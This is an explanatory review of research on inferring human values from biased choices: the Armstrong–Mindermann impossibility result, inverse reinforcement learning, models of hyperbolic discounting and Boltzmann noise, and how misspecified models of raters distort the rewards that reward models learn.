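The first argument is that a reasonable pair of values and biases contains a lot of detail about the biases. In one experiment, recalling the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how large this effect is for each person and product, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The second argument is that judgements about rationality depend on who makes them. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically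 different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair would therefore include information about the judge as well as the person being judged. The third argument is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer values from behaviour.

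### Does simplicity really fail?

These arguments support the claim that a reasonable pair is complex, but the person's behaviour is also very complex, and the conjecture requires the pair to be more complex than the shortest program for that behaviour. Suppose the shortest program works by simulating the person's actual values and biases. A degenerate pair would then have to contain that program, making it slightly longer than the reasonable pair. The best reply is that a reasonable pair must also specify how far each action falls short of what the person values. This takes extra information unless there is a simple way to compute it from the behaviour, and nobody has found one. The conjecture is plausible, especially if the brain has no clean division between a planner and a reward, but the case for it is much weaker than the proofs.

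The reversed pair is a problem even without the conjecture, though a smaller one than it might seem, because a simplicity prior typically halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of length. Ten extra bits would make the reversed pair about 1,000 times less likely. One could similarly put a minus sign in a law of physics and another in the rule for applying it, but this doesn't worry physicists because both versions make the same predictions. The sign matters for values because a developer would take the reward out of the pair, discard the planner, and train a system to maximize the reward. If the sign were wrong, the result would be disastrous, and no further observation of the person could correct the error.

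The programming language determines how many bits the minus signs add, and even which version is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their results hold only for "reasonable" languages, in which the basic operations are short. One could invent a language in which the correct pair is the single character 0. Changing the language changes all lengths by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. If a language had short words for human values and human mistakes, Occam's razor would not be what identified the correct pair, because the language's designer would have put in the judgements that the observer hoped to infer. A reward model built on a language model may start with some such judgements, as human writing is full of opinions about what counts as a mistake. But fitting it to labels adjusts it to predict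 choices, whether or not they are mistakes.

Other definitions of simplicity don't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a small change to the program would stop the greedy pair from having to work out the person's behaviour again for each action it considers, so a penalty on running time may not rule it out. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be similarly complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a mixture that treats the person as indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

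Machine learning rarely uses Kolmogorov complexity to favour simpler models. It uses regularization, which applies various penalties during training. Rohin Shah, introducing a post by Armstrong on the same result, notes that the proof doesn't clearly extend to regularization, but he considers the proof suggestive.

### How people read each other

People infer each other's preferences all the time and are often right. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this requires people to share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and aren't learned from observation. They call these normative assumptions. A later post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, defines a normative assumption as anything that distinguishes between compatible pairs. Assuming that people are fully rational would count, as would a list of known biases.

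Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show that exactly opposite rewards can explain the same choice. Alice has a full house and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the better hand wins the money. She may want the money and be relying on the probabilities. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens.

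To learn what Alice values in real life, we would watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. *Figuring out what Alice wants* points out that this works only because we assume Alice is like other people. An agent could love Bob and still act in every situation as a money-loving Alice would, although we wouldn't recognize it as human. The post calls learning values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people's assumptions are similar enough for developers to extract and reuse.

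Looking inside Alice's head might also help. If she computes the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she wants the money. But an observer would need to know which processes in her brain represent odds and which represent winning. Armstrong's post also gives an example where knowing the full mechanism isn't enough. A simple agent presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another. With the same mechanism, the switch could be coercive brain surgery that overrides what the agent wants, a release from obligations that had held it back, or a change in what it enjoys.

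Asking people what they value does not solve the problem, because what they say is part of their behaviour and the theorem covers it too. *Normative assumptions*, another post about the problem, adds that people sometimes lie, and that their opinions about their own values are biased and inconsistent. Trusting what they say is therefore also a normative assumption, though it can be a good one. For example, if a rater learns some pharmacology and then says that answer A was a mistake, there is little reason to doubt it.

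It is unclear how many assumptions developers would need. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a few obvious examples would be enough. For instance, someone who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, evidently doesn't value the opposite of what they do. Armstrong answered that each example rules out some bad rewards, but that many simpler than the right one remain, and that supplying enough examples amounts to writing the right reward by hand. In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong considers a more optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number labelled as a bias, do much to separate values from biases.

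Armstrong and Mindermann defend their conjecture by saying that people disagree about rationality, but explain how we understand each other by saying that people agree about it. These claims can both be true, because people agree about easy cases but not hard ones. Nearly everyone would say that a rater who picks the wrong answer about the medicines has made a mistake, but they would agree much less about whether a rater who prefers a comforting answer to a blunt one has.

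Researchers can also study how people err in tasks where their aims are obvious. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) mentions work that estimated drivers' skill by assuming they didn't want to hit obstacles. Other researchers assume a particular form of bias, such as impatience, and estimate it together with the person's values. Both approaches work only if people err in the same way when they make the choices that developers care about.

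### Why better predictions don't help

Paul Christiano, who was first author on the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons of video clips, reached a similar conclusion in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines that we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open, and thinks we may eventually learn from cognitive science that it wasn't well defined.

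Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. But Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person includes the person's mistakes, so a system built on it could imitate the person but not do better. To do better, the system needs a model of mistakes that specifies which parts of the behaviour to discard. Accuracy can't test such a model, because every split between values and mistakes that fits the behaviour predicts it equally well. Christiano therefore calls the model of mistakes "the main affair". He expects that writing one down would be about as hard as writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

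A system trained with a reward model is limited more by how well raters can judge outputs than by how well they can do the task themselves. People can recognize a good backflip without being able to program one, and a system trained on their comparisons can produce outputs that no rater could have made. But if the reward model predicts the raters' choices perfectly, further training only makes the system better at producing what they would pick.

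Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doubts that this extends to designing a city or running a company. Such a model probably also suits raters who check whether a summary matches a short article, but not raters who judge medical advice without medical knowledge.

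### A biased user who looks unbiased

Assuming much more about people does not always remove this problem. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes users who all want the same thing, learn from experience in the same known way, and differ only in whether they perceive their experiences accurately. An observer who sees only their choices can still be unable to tell the biased users from the unbiased ones.

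In their model, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which succeeds with an unknown probability μ. After each outcome the user updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. To choose again, they draw a random value for each option from their current beliefs and pick the highest, a method called Thompson sampling. A user with a fixed bias perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option that truly succeeds with probability μ therefore appears to succeed with probability

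ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

Suppose a second user is unbiased, and their options actually succeed with probability ν. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they make their first choice with the same probabilities. After any given choice, both perceive a success with the same probability, so their updated beliefs and next choices also have the same probabilities. By induction, a sequence of choices of any length has the same probability for both users, so no method that uses only choices can distinguish them better than guessing.

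The bias can even reverse which option the user prefers. Suppose a user chooses between two AI assistants, one correct 60% of the time and the other 20%. The user sees correct answers as successes only 30% of the time, because they come with qualifications, and wrong answers as successes 80% of the time, because they sound confident. The better assistant then appears to succeed 50% of the time (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) and the worse one 70%. The user comes to prefer the worse assistant and behaves exactly like an unbiased user for whom it really is better. Biechy and colleagues included a bias of this strength in their simulations, and classifiers trained on 500-round histories identified the biased users 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing.

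An observer who also sees the real outcomes can tell the two users apart. This is an important limit on the theorem, because developers can often check whether an answer was correct. Knowing that an answer was wrong doesn't establish that the user cares about correctness, but Biechy and colleagues assume that the user does.

### Testing users by making things fail

Biechy and colleagues also studied confirmation bias, in which users overlook more of an option's failures the more they believe in it. In 1,824 of 4,000 simulated runs, this bias trapped users on an option that worked only half the time. By round 1,000, biased users had lost 17 times as much value as unbiased ones.

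An observer who can intervene can also use the trap to detect the bias, by making an option fail every time the user picks it. An unbiased user soon gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias sees the failures as successes and keeps picking it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to classify users correctly 95% of the time. A gentler method, which let users choose freely and made the option fail only when they picked it, took 27 rounds and imposed about 10 failures on unbiased users.

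Those numbers are for an extreme bias, under which a user initially notices fewer than one forced failure in 3,000. When users noticed about one in nine, the gentler method didn't reach the target within 600 rounds, but forcing users to stay with the option still reached it in about 24.

Interventions can completely fail to reveal a fixed bias. A user who misses half the successes but never mistakes a failure for a success (u = 0.5, v = 0) sees a forced failure as a failure, as does the matching unbiased user, so both react in the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that no scheme of forced failures can separate the two. If v is above zero, the biased user will perceive some forced failures as successes, which makes the users distinguishable in principle, but nobody has worked out how many interventions this would take.

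Biechy and colleagues didn't test people, and they consider 16 consecutive failures far too disruptive for real use. They also want a strict ban on fabricating outcomes, and they recommend low-stakes tests that users consent to, with evidence users can check. For the medicines, researchers could show raters a reliable reference on drug interactions and see whether their choices change.

The impossibility proof covers only fixed biases, so whether choices alone can reveal confirmation bias remains open. Labels on pairs of outputs are similarly ambiguous when raters overlook some of the differences between the outputs. Data from many people might help if they all face the same options, because an observer could learn about the options from the whole group and look for individuals who respond to them unusually. But if people's circumstances can vary without restriction, a biased population can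 behave exactly like an unbiased one in different circumstances.

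## Inferring preferences when the bias is modelled

Since choices alone cannot separate values from biases, anyone who infers values from choices has to assume something about how people choose. Early researchers assumed that people choose perfectly. Later ones allowed for random errors and then for particular biases, and some have tried to learn the biases from data.

### From perfect choosers to noisy ones

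*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of recovering an objective from behaviour to control theory, where Rudolf Kalman studied it in 1964. Stuart Russell brought it into AI in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to Rawat and Rust, Russell and Ng wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain reward functions for training artificial agents. They also thought that a reward function often describes behaviour more compactly than a list of actions, as when a driver's wish to get home quickly explains many separate turns.

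Ng and Russell assumed that the observed agent behaves optimally. Even then, many rewards fit the behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action optimal, so they looked for the reward under which the agent's policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

This works badly when people make mistakes, because there may be no reward under which their behaviour is clearly the best. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed instead that the probability of a path is proportional to e to the power of its total reward. This is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, applied to whole paths. They tested it on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. From a fifth of the usable trips, their algorithm estimated how undesirable the drivers found each type of road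 and turn. It then predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from their start and end points. On average, the predictions matched 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% for a method that always predicted the fastest route.

The inferred preferences depend on the form of noise the observer assumes. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes, and routes 1 and 2 begin with the same turn. If the driver's errors apply to whole routes, the driver takes each one a third of the time. If the driver instead picks at random at each junction, route 3 gets 50% of the trips and the others get 25% each. An observer who wrongly assumed errors over whole routes would score route 3 higher by ln 2, or about 0.7, though the driver doesn't prefer it.

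An observer who knows the form of the noise can infer the reward from varied observations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing agents with this kind of noise in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

But many human errors are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose this person values not smoking more than smoking by 1. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives a 27% chance of smoking on any given day, so one cigarette could easily be a slip. Now suppose an observer uses this model to judge whether the person prefers smoking by 1 or not smoking by 1. Each day of smoking multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7.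 After 30 days, the odds have moved by a factor of about ten trillion, so watching for longer makes the observer more confident of the wrong conclusion.

### Why people abandon their plans

One explanation for the smoker's behaviour is hyperbolic discounting, in which rewards lose value quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows. In its simplest form, a reward that comes after t steps counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value.

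Suppose a person is walking towards a meal worth 10 and will pass a treat worth 6 two steps before the meal. They can have only one.

| Where the person is | Value of the treat | Value of the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps before the treat | 6/4 = 1.50 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
| Two steps before | 6/3 = 2.00 | 10/5 = 2.00 |
| One step before | 6/2 = 3.00 | 10/4 = 2.50 |
| At the treat | 6/1 = 6.00 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

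The person sets out for the meal and eats the treat, even though neither has changed and the person has learned nothing new.

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, in which each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same number γ. The meal is then always worth 10γ²/6 times as much as the treat, so the preference never reverses. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof that no other form of discounting rules out such reversals. It also cites extensive evidence that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. People often prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but some switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

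How such a person plans depends on whether they expect the reversal. A naive planner expects to keep their present preferences, so they head for the meal and give in to the treat on the way. A sophisticated planner predicts this and may take a longer route to avoid the treat. Suppose the longer route branches off ten steps before the treat. From there, the treat is worth 6/11, or 0.55, and the meal by the direct route would be worth 10/13, or 0.77, if the planner were sure to reach it. A detour that adds five steps leaves the meal worth 10/18, or 0.56, so the sophisticated planner takes it. If the detour adds six steps, the meal is worth only 0.53, and they knowingly go for the treat.

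### Inferring values, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues built a model of people who may discount hyperbolically and may also have false beliefs. Each simulated person has initial beliefs, a value for each outcome, a discount rate, a level of random error, and a type (naive, sophisticated or free of discounting). The observer starts with a prior probability for every combination of these features, then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each prior by the probability that such a person would act as the observed person did. The result gives joint probabilities for values and biases, including, for example, which values are plausible if the person is naive.

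They illustrate this with people looking for lunch on a small street map. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but it leads past a doughnut shop, and she goes in. A simple preference for doughnuts does little to explain her path, because she passed up a nearer branch of the same shop. The model therefore implies that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist them.

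The example of the treat and the meal shows how informative this can be. Suppose an observer knows that a person is naive and discounts by 1/(1 + t), and that the treat is worth 6. If the person is three steps from the treat and sets out for the meal, the meal must be worth more than 9. If they then stop for the treat, the meal must be worth less than 18. If the person didn't discount and went straight to the meal, the observer would learn only that the meal is worth more than 6.

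Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. She may be sophisticated and avoiding temptation. But her route also passes a closed noodle shop, so she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. Both explanations are possible under the model, and deciding between them would require further evidence about what she knew.

In another example, a person chooses doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, because the café trip took a detour that makes sense as a way to avoid temptation. Under a model without hyperbolic discounting, the person prefers doughnuts and the café trip is an error.

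### Comparison with human judges

Because the people were imaginary, Evans and colleagues could not check these inferences against true preferences. They instead compared the inferences with the judgements of human subjects in three experiments.

In the first experiment, 120 subjects saw either Alice's or Beth's route, after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated the plausibility of several explanations from 1 to 3. They gave the highest rating to giving in to temptation for Alice and to avoiding temptation for Beth. Explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk got lower ratings.

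The second experiment left out the earlier trips and didn't tell subjects whether the person knew which shops were open. Subjects wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's, and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the explanations similarly, and its three most likely explanations in each case were the same as the subjects'. Temptation scored lower in the model because it explains the routes only if the person's values lie in a narrow range.

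In the third experiment, 50 subjects saw the person who chose doughnuts twice and the café once, and 54% thought this person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59%, but the uncertainty range for the human figure is 47% to 61%, so subjects may have been evenly split. That would still show that many of them didn't simply count choices.

These experiments show that people allow for temptation and ignorance when they infer others' preferences, and that a fairly simple model can make similar allowances. They are weaker evidence that the inferences are right, since the human judges could make the same mistake as the model. Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at judging familiar situations like these, and they call for other standards of accuracy in future work.

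Knowing that somebody discounts hyperbolically may also not be enough to infer their preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that such a person's behaviour does not in general reveal enough about their reward to identify the correct optimal policy. For example, suppose a person is indifferent between a meal worth 10 that arrives in two steps and a snack worth 3.33 that they can have now, because both have a discounted value of 3.33. They would behave in the same way at that moment if both options were snacks. But from three steps earlier, the meal is worth 1.67 and the snack 0.83. Under exponential discounting, options that tie at one moment also tie at every earlier moment, so mistaking the meal for a snack would do no harm.

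The best policy is also unclear when preferences reverse. Skalse and Abate point out that if someone buys a gym membership and then prefers to go home, it isn't clear whether the best policy would make them exercise. A developer would have to decide whether the earlier or later preferences count.

### Learning the bias from data

In Evans and colleagues' approach, researchers have to think of a bias before they can infer it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner by training a neural network to predict what a person would do, given a map and a reward. Once the network predicts well, a researcher can keep it fixed and adjust the reward until the network's predictions match the behaviour of someone whose reward is unknown.

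This needs further assumptions, because every reward fits every behaviour under some planner. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That still leaves a person who maximizes a reward indistinguishable from one who minimizes its opposite, so they tried adding each of two further assumptions:

- **Some rewards are known.** They trained the network on 7,000 tasks in which they knew the simulated person's reward, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 other tasks.
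- **The person is close to optimal.** They first trained the network to copy simulated optimal agents. They then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 examples of the person's behaviour, without knowing any of the rewards.

They tested both methods on 12 simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. Six of them were, respectively, optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident about their moves succeeding. The other six had the same traits with Boltzmann noise added. The table shows the true reward an optimal planner would earn using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The network had learned to copy an optimal agent in the second column and a Boltzmann-rational agent in the third, regardless of the simulated person's traits.

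| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn from known rewards | Learn from near-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Sophisticated with noise | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 |
| Overconfident with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one, and known rewards helped most with the noisy hyperbolic discounters. But neural networks plan only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner, the inferred rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum for the optimal person, about ten percentage points more than with either learning method. They conclude that the accuracy lost to approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

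The paper's results for the other people suggest a less pessimistic conclusion. The exact planner assumed nearly optimal behaviour and scored below 9% for two of the noisy people, so its average over all 12 was 71.9%, well below the averages for both learning methods. An exact planner that also allowed for the right amount of noise would be a fairer comparison.

A developer who chooses a method by how well it predicts behaviour can end up with one whose inferred rewards are almost worthless. Shah and colleagues tried the near-optimality method without first training the network on optimal agents. This version was the best at predicting the optimal person's moves on new maps, with 72% correct compared with 64% for the full method, yet acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner, whose inferred rewards were nearly perfect, predicted only 26% of the moves.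 High accuracy is difficult because several moves are often equally good.

All the people were simulated, and the tasks were much simpler than judging a written answer. Shah and colleagues also warn that real people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, which would undermine the assumption both methods make. For example, a planner learned from someone's ratings of summaries might not describe how the same person rates medical advice.

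### When mistakes reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a perfectly rational one, provided that the observer has the right model of the bias.

They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. They produced eight kinds of irrationality by changing one part of this calculation at a time. For example, inflating the probability of good outcomes gives optimism, and replacing the sum of rewards with the largest one gives a form of duration neglect.

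Chan and colleagues' clearest example is a simulated driver who wants to merge into traffic and may care a little or a lot about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way in both cases, so an observer learns almost nothing about how much speed matters to the driver. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges normally if speed matters little, but goes off the road to overtake if it matters a lot. Chan and colleagues considered four possible rewards, so the initial uncertainty was ln 4, or 1.39. Watching the far-sighted driver reduced it by 0.004, and watching the short-sighted one reduced it by 0.70, about as much as ruling out two of the four possibilities.

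They also prove that in some environments the reward can be inferred completely from certain irrational behaviour but not at all from rational behaviour. Boltzmann errors can make this possible because their frequency depends on how much better one option is than another, and perfectly rational choices don't reveal the size of that difference.

In simulations with 20 random environments, seven of the eight irrationalities were more informative than rationality at some strength, and the exception was a model of loss aversion. This comparison favours the biases because it takes each one at its most informative strength. Many other strengths made inference harder, especially the extreme ones, and people can't choose how biased they are. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but they haven't tested this.

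The benefit depends on modelling the bias well. Wrongly treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational can be worse than not observing them at all. But an imperfect model can also help, since in many of the simulations an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

The medicine example shows why an approximate model of the bias can be good enough. Suppose raters value the correct answer 1 unit more than the wrong one, but a confident tone adds 2 to the log-odds of picking the wrong one. An observer who thinks the tone adds 1.5 will underestimate the gap in value, putting it at 0.5, but will still rank the answers correctly. The observer will get the ranking wrong only if they think the tone adds less than 1.

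### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

Modelling each bias separately takes a lot of work. An easier approach is to keep the Boltzmann model and adjust its rationality parameter β to match how well people choose. Ghosal and colleagues did this for demonstrations of a task, comparisons between two attempts, and decisions about when to stop a robot. People may be much better at one kind of feedback than another. For instance, demonstrating a task with awkward controls is harder than recognizing which of two attempts went better.

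They estimate β by giving people a known goal, asking for feedback that serves it, and finding the β that best explains what they do. When a reward model uses only comparisons, a single β for all of them only rescales the scores. When it combines several kinds of feedback, the β for each kind determines its weight.

In simulations, overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person choosing between two options picks the one whose reward is lower by 1. Under the true reward, this choice has a probability of 27% if β is 1, but about 1 in 22,000 if β is 10. An observer who assumes the higher value will therefore reject the true reward after very few mistakes. Underestimating β makes the observer more cautious, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring in that direction.

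Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases. It improved inference from simulated people who were short-sighted or who cared mostly about the most intense moment. It did not help with optimists, whose best-fitting β varied from one reward to another, so a value estimated on one task didn't carry over to the next. Even where fitting β helped, an observer with the correct model of the bias often did far better.

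Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. For each goal, the researchers estimated β from the other four. Using these estimates improved inference from the demonstrations but made no difference to the comparisons, which people already answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request. The simulations suggest this is because comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people err a lot and less informative when they err little.

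Calibration of this kind could expose the problem in the medicine example. If developers told raters to pick the correct answer and most still picked the wrong one, the best-fitting β for that question would be negative, a clear sign that the labels favour the wrong answer. But a single β estimated from a mix of easy and hard questions would probably be positive, which would hide the problem.

Horter and colleagues let β vary from one comparison to the next. They use a language model to estimate the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and lower β towards zero as that probability rises. Since β stays above zero, a biased label can lose most of its influence but never counts in favour of the answer the rater rejected.

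### People who are still learning

The methods described so far treat a person's way of choosing as fixed, but people often learn what they like by trying things. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider an observer who sees what a learner chooses but not how much the learner enjoys it. Their example is a service that recommends films to someone still discovering which genres they like.

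The first assumption is only that the learner's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the learner by always guessing that the learner's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner faces the same options each time, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than the learner's.

Observing someone's choices may never fully reveal their preferences. Someone who always watches thrillers might like only thrillers or might like every genre equally, and both fit the choices perfectly. Whatever the observer guesses will be badly wrong in at least one of these cases, and more observations of the same choices won't help. This limits how well a recommender could choose a replacement if thrillers became unavailable.

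The observer can learn more if the learner makes Boltzmann errors with a known β and the learner's estimates of each option's value converge to the truth. The observer counts how often the learner has picked each option and converts the counts into values. If a viewer has chosen thrillers 600 times and comedies 200 times, the estimated gap is ln(600/200)/β, or about 1.1 when β = 1. The viewer's early choices reflect mistaken ideas of what they like, but those choices make up a shrinking share of the total.

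Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total error after T choices grows in proportion to √T, the observer's total error grows at most about as fast as √(T log T), so the average error per choice shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is weaker when the learner rarely picks some of the options, because a few choices provide little evidence of how much worse those options are.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that their Boltzmann learner isn't a good model of bounded rationality, since its estimates eventually become exact. The model also assumes that people experience the results of their choices, as film viewers do. Raters of AI outputs usually don't, so their estimates may never improve.

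## What happens when the assumed model of the rater is wrong

An observer's model of the rater, whether assumed or learned from data, will differ somewhat from how the rater really chooses. This mismatch, called misspecification, matters less if small mismatches cause only small errors in the inferred values. This is true in the medicine example, where the error in the inferred gap in value is only as large as the observer's error about the effect of a confident tone. In other cases, a small mismatch can cause a much larger error.

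### A tiny quirk that reverses the conclusion

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how far a wrong model of the person can move the inferred reward. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of each action's true probability divided by its assumed probability, averaged over the actions the person really takes. The divergence is zero if the model is exactly right. In the medicine example, raters pick the wrong answer 73% of the time, but a model that uses their true values and ignores the effect of tone would predict 27%, so the divergence is 0.46.

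Their first theorem concerns choices from a continuous range, such as how far to push a joystick. For any assumed model and any set of recorded choices, one can construct a hypothetical rater whose true reward is very far from the inferred one, even though the rater behaves almost exactly as the model predicts and was most likely to make each of the recorded choices.

Hong and colleagues give an example that amounts to setting a dial between 0 and 1. Some people like low settings and others like high ones. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality sees someone set the dial to 1 and concludes that this person likes high settings. But suppose that people who like low settings are also drawn to settings within a trillionth of 1, which makes each of those settings a billion times more likely. The range is so narrow that they land in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the Boltzmann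 model describes their choices almost perfectly. Yet an observer who knew about this quirk would take a setting of exactly 1 as strong evidence that the person likes low settings.

Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with the recorded choices, and even a person with the quirk would rarely produce such a record. The construction also doesn't carry over to a rater who picks between two outputs. The rater's more likely choice has a probability of at least one half, so a model that gets that probability badly wrong isn't a close match to the rater.

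### When the error stays in proportion

Hong and colleagues' second theorem gives a condition under which a small mismatch can cause only a small error:

(inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ (2/c) × divergence.

The strong log-concavity condition requires the fit to get worse at an increasing rate as the reward moves away from its best-fitting value. The number c is the minimum rate of that increase, so a larger c means the data distinguish more sharply between rewards.

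With unlimited data, the true reward's average loss under the assumed model equals the lowest loss any model could achieve plus the divergence. The fitted reward's loss can't be below that minimum, so it is lower than the true reward's by at most the divergence. But any reward at a distance x from the fitted one has a loss at least cx²/2 higher than the fitted reward's. The true reward must therefore be close to the fitted reward if the divergence is small.

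Suppose the observer in the medicine example considers value gaps between −1 and 1, which makes c about 0.2. If tone adds 0.2 to the log-odds, the theorem limits the squared error to 0.042, and the actual squared error is 0.04. If tone adds 2, the limit is 4.7 and the actual squared error is 4. The theorem holds in both cases, but in the second the fitted reward ranks the wrong answer higher, so keeping the error in proportion to the mismatch does not ensure a correct ranking when the mismatch is large.

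The guarantee also weakens when raters nearly always agree, because a small error in the choice probability then produces a large error in the implied gap. A probability of 99% implies a gap of 4.6, while 99.9% implies 6.9. If the observer considers gaps of up to 7, c falls to about 0.0009 and the limit becomes about 200 times looser.

Log-concavity rules out someone who becomes less likely to choose chocolate over vanilla as chocolate becomes more valuable to them. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this seemingly safe assumption fails. Going up is the best move when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so seeing someone go up doesn't reveal whether the reward is low or high.

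They also prove that for two common biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs about the effects of actions, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the bias. But these bounds can be too loose to be useful. For example, if a person has two possible actions, rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.98, and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.97, the theorem allows a divergence of up to 67.

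### Experiments with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested whether natural biases cause large errors in the inferred reward. In one set of simulations, people crossed a small grid towards a distant goal worth 3 or settled for a nearer square worth 1. Their moves went astray 30% of the time. Some people underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about later rewards. In another set, simulated pilots landed a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander, and the observer had to infer where they were trying to land. Some pilots misjudged the power of their engines, and others were still learning. In both sets, small divergences between the assumed model and actual behaviour came with small errors in the inferred reward.

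Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a neural network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer's model of the player combined a nearly optimal pilot with this imitation. The error in the inferred landing site shrank as the imitation's share grew.

These results are encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one unknown number in each task, and the assumed models of the rater improved by moving directly towards the true model. A reward model for text has to infer far more, and a more realistic model of raters might correct one bias while leaving another that had partly cancelled it.

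Large mismatches can do much more damage, as Chan and colleagues found when they treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because they don't take a larger, more distant one into account. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that the larger reward can't be much better.

### Which mismatches are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mismatches between the assumed model and the person's behavior are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will still correctly infer the best policy if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact frequencies. The medicine raters don't meet this condition because they usually pick the wrong answer.

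Ranking all policies correctly is harder. The Boltzmann model can then be wrong only about the value of β, because that error just rescales the rewards. An observer who assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no margin for error by either standard.

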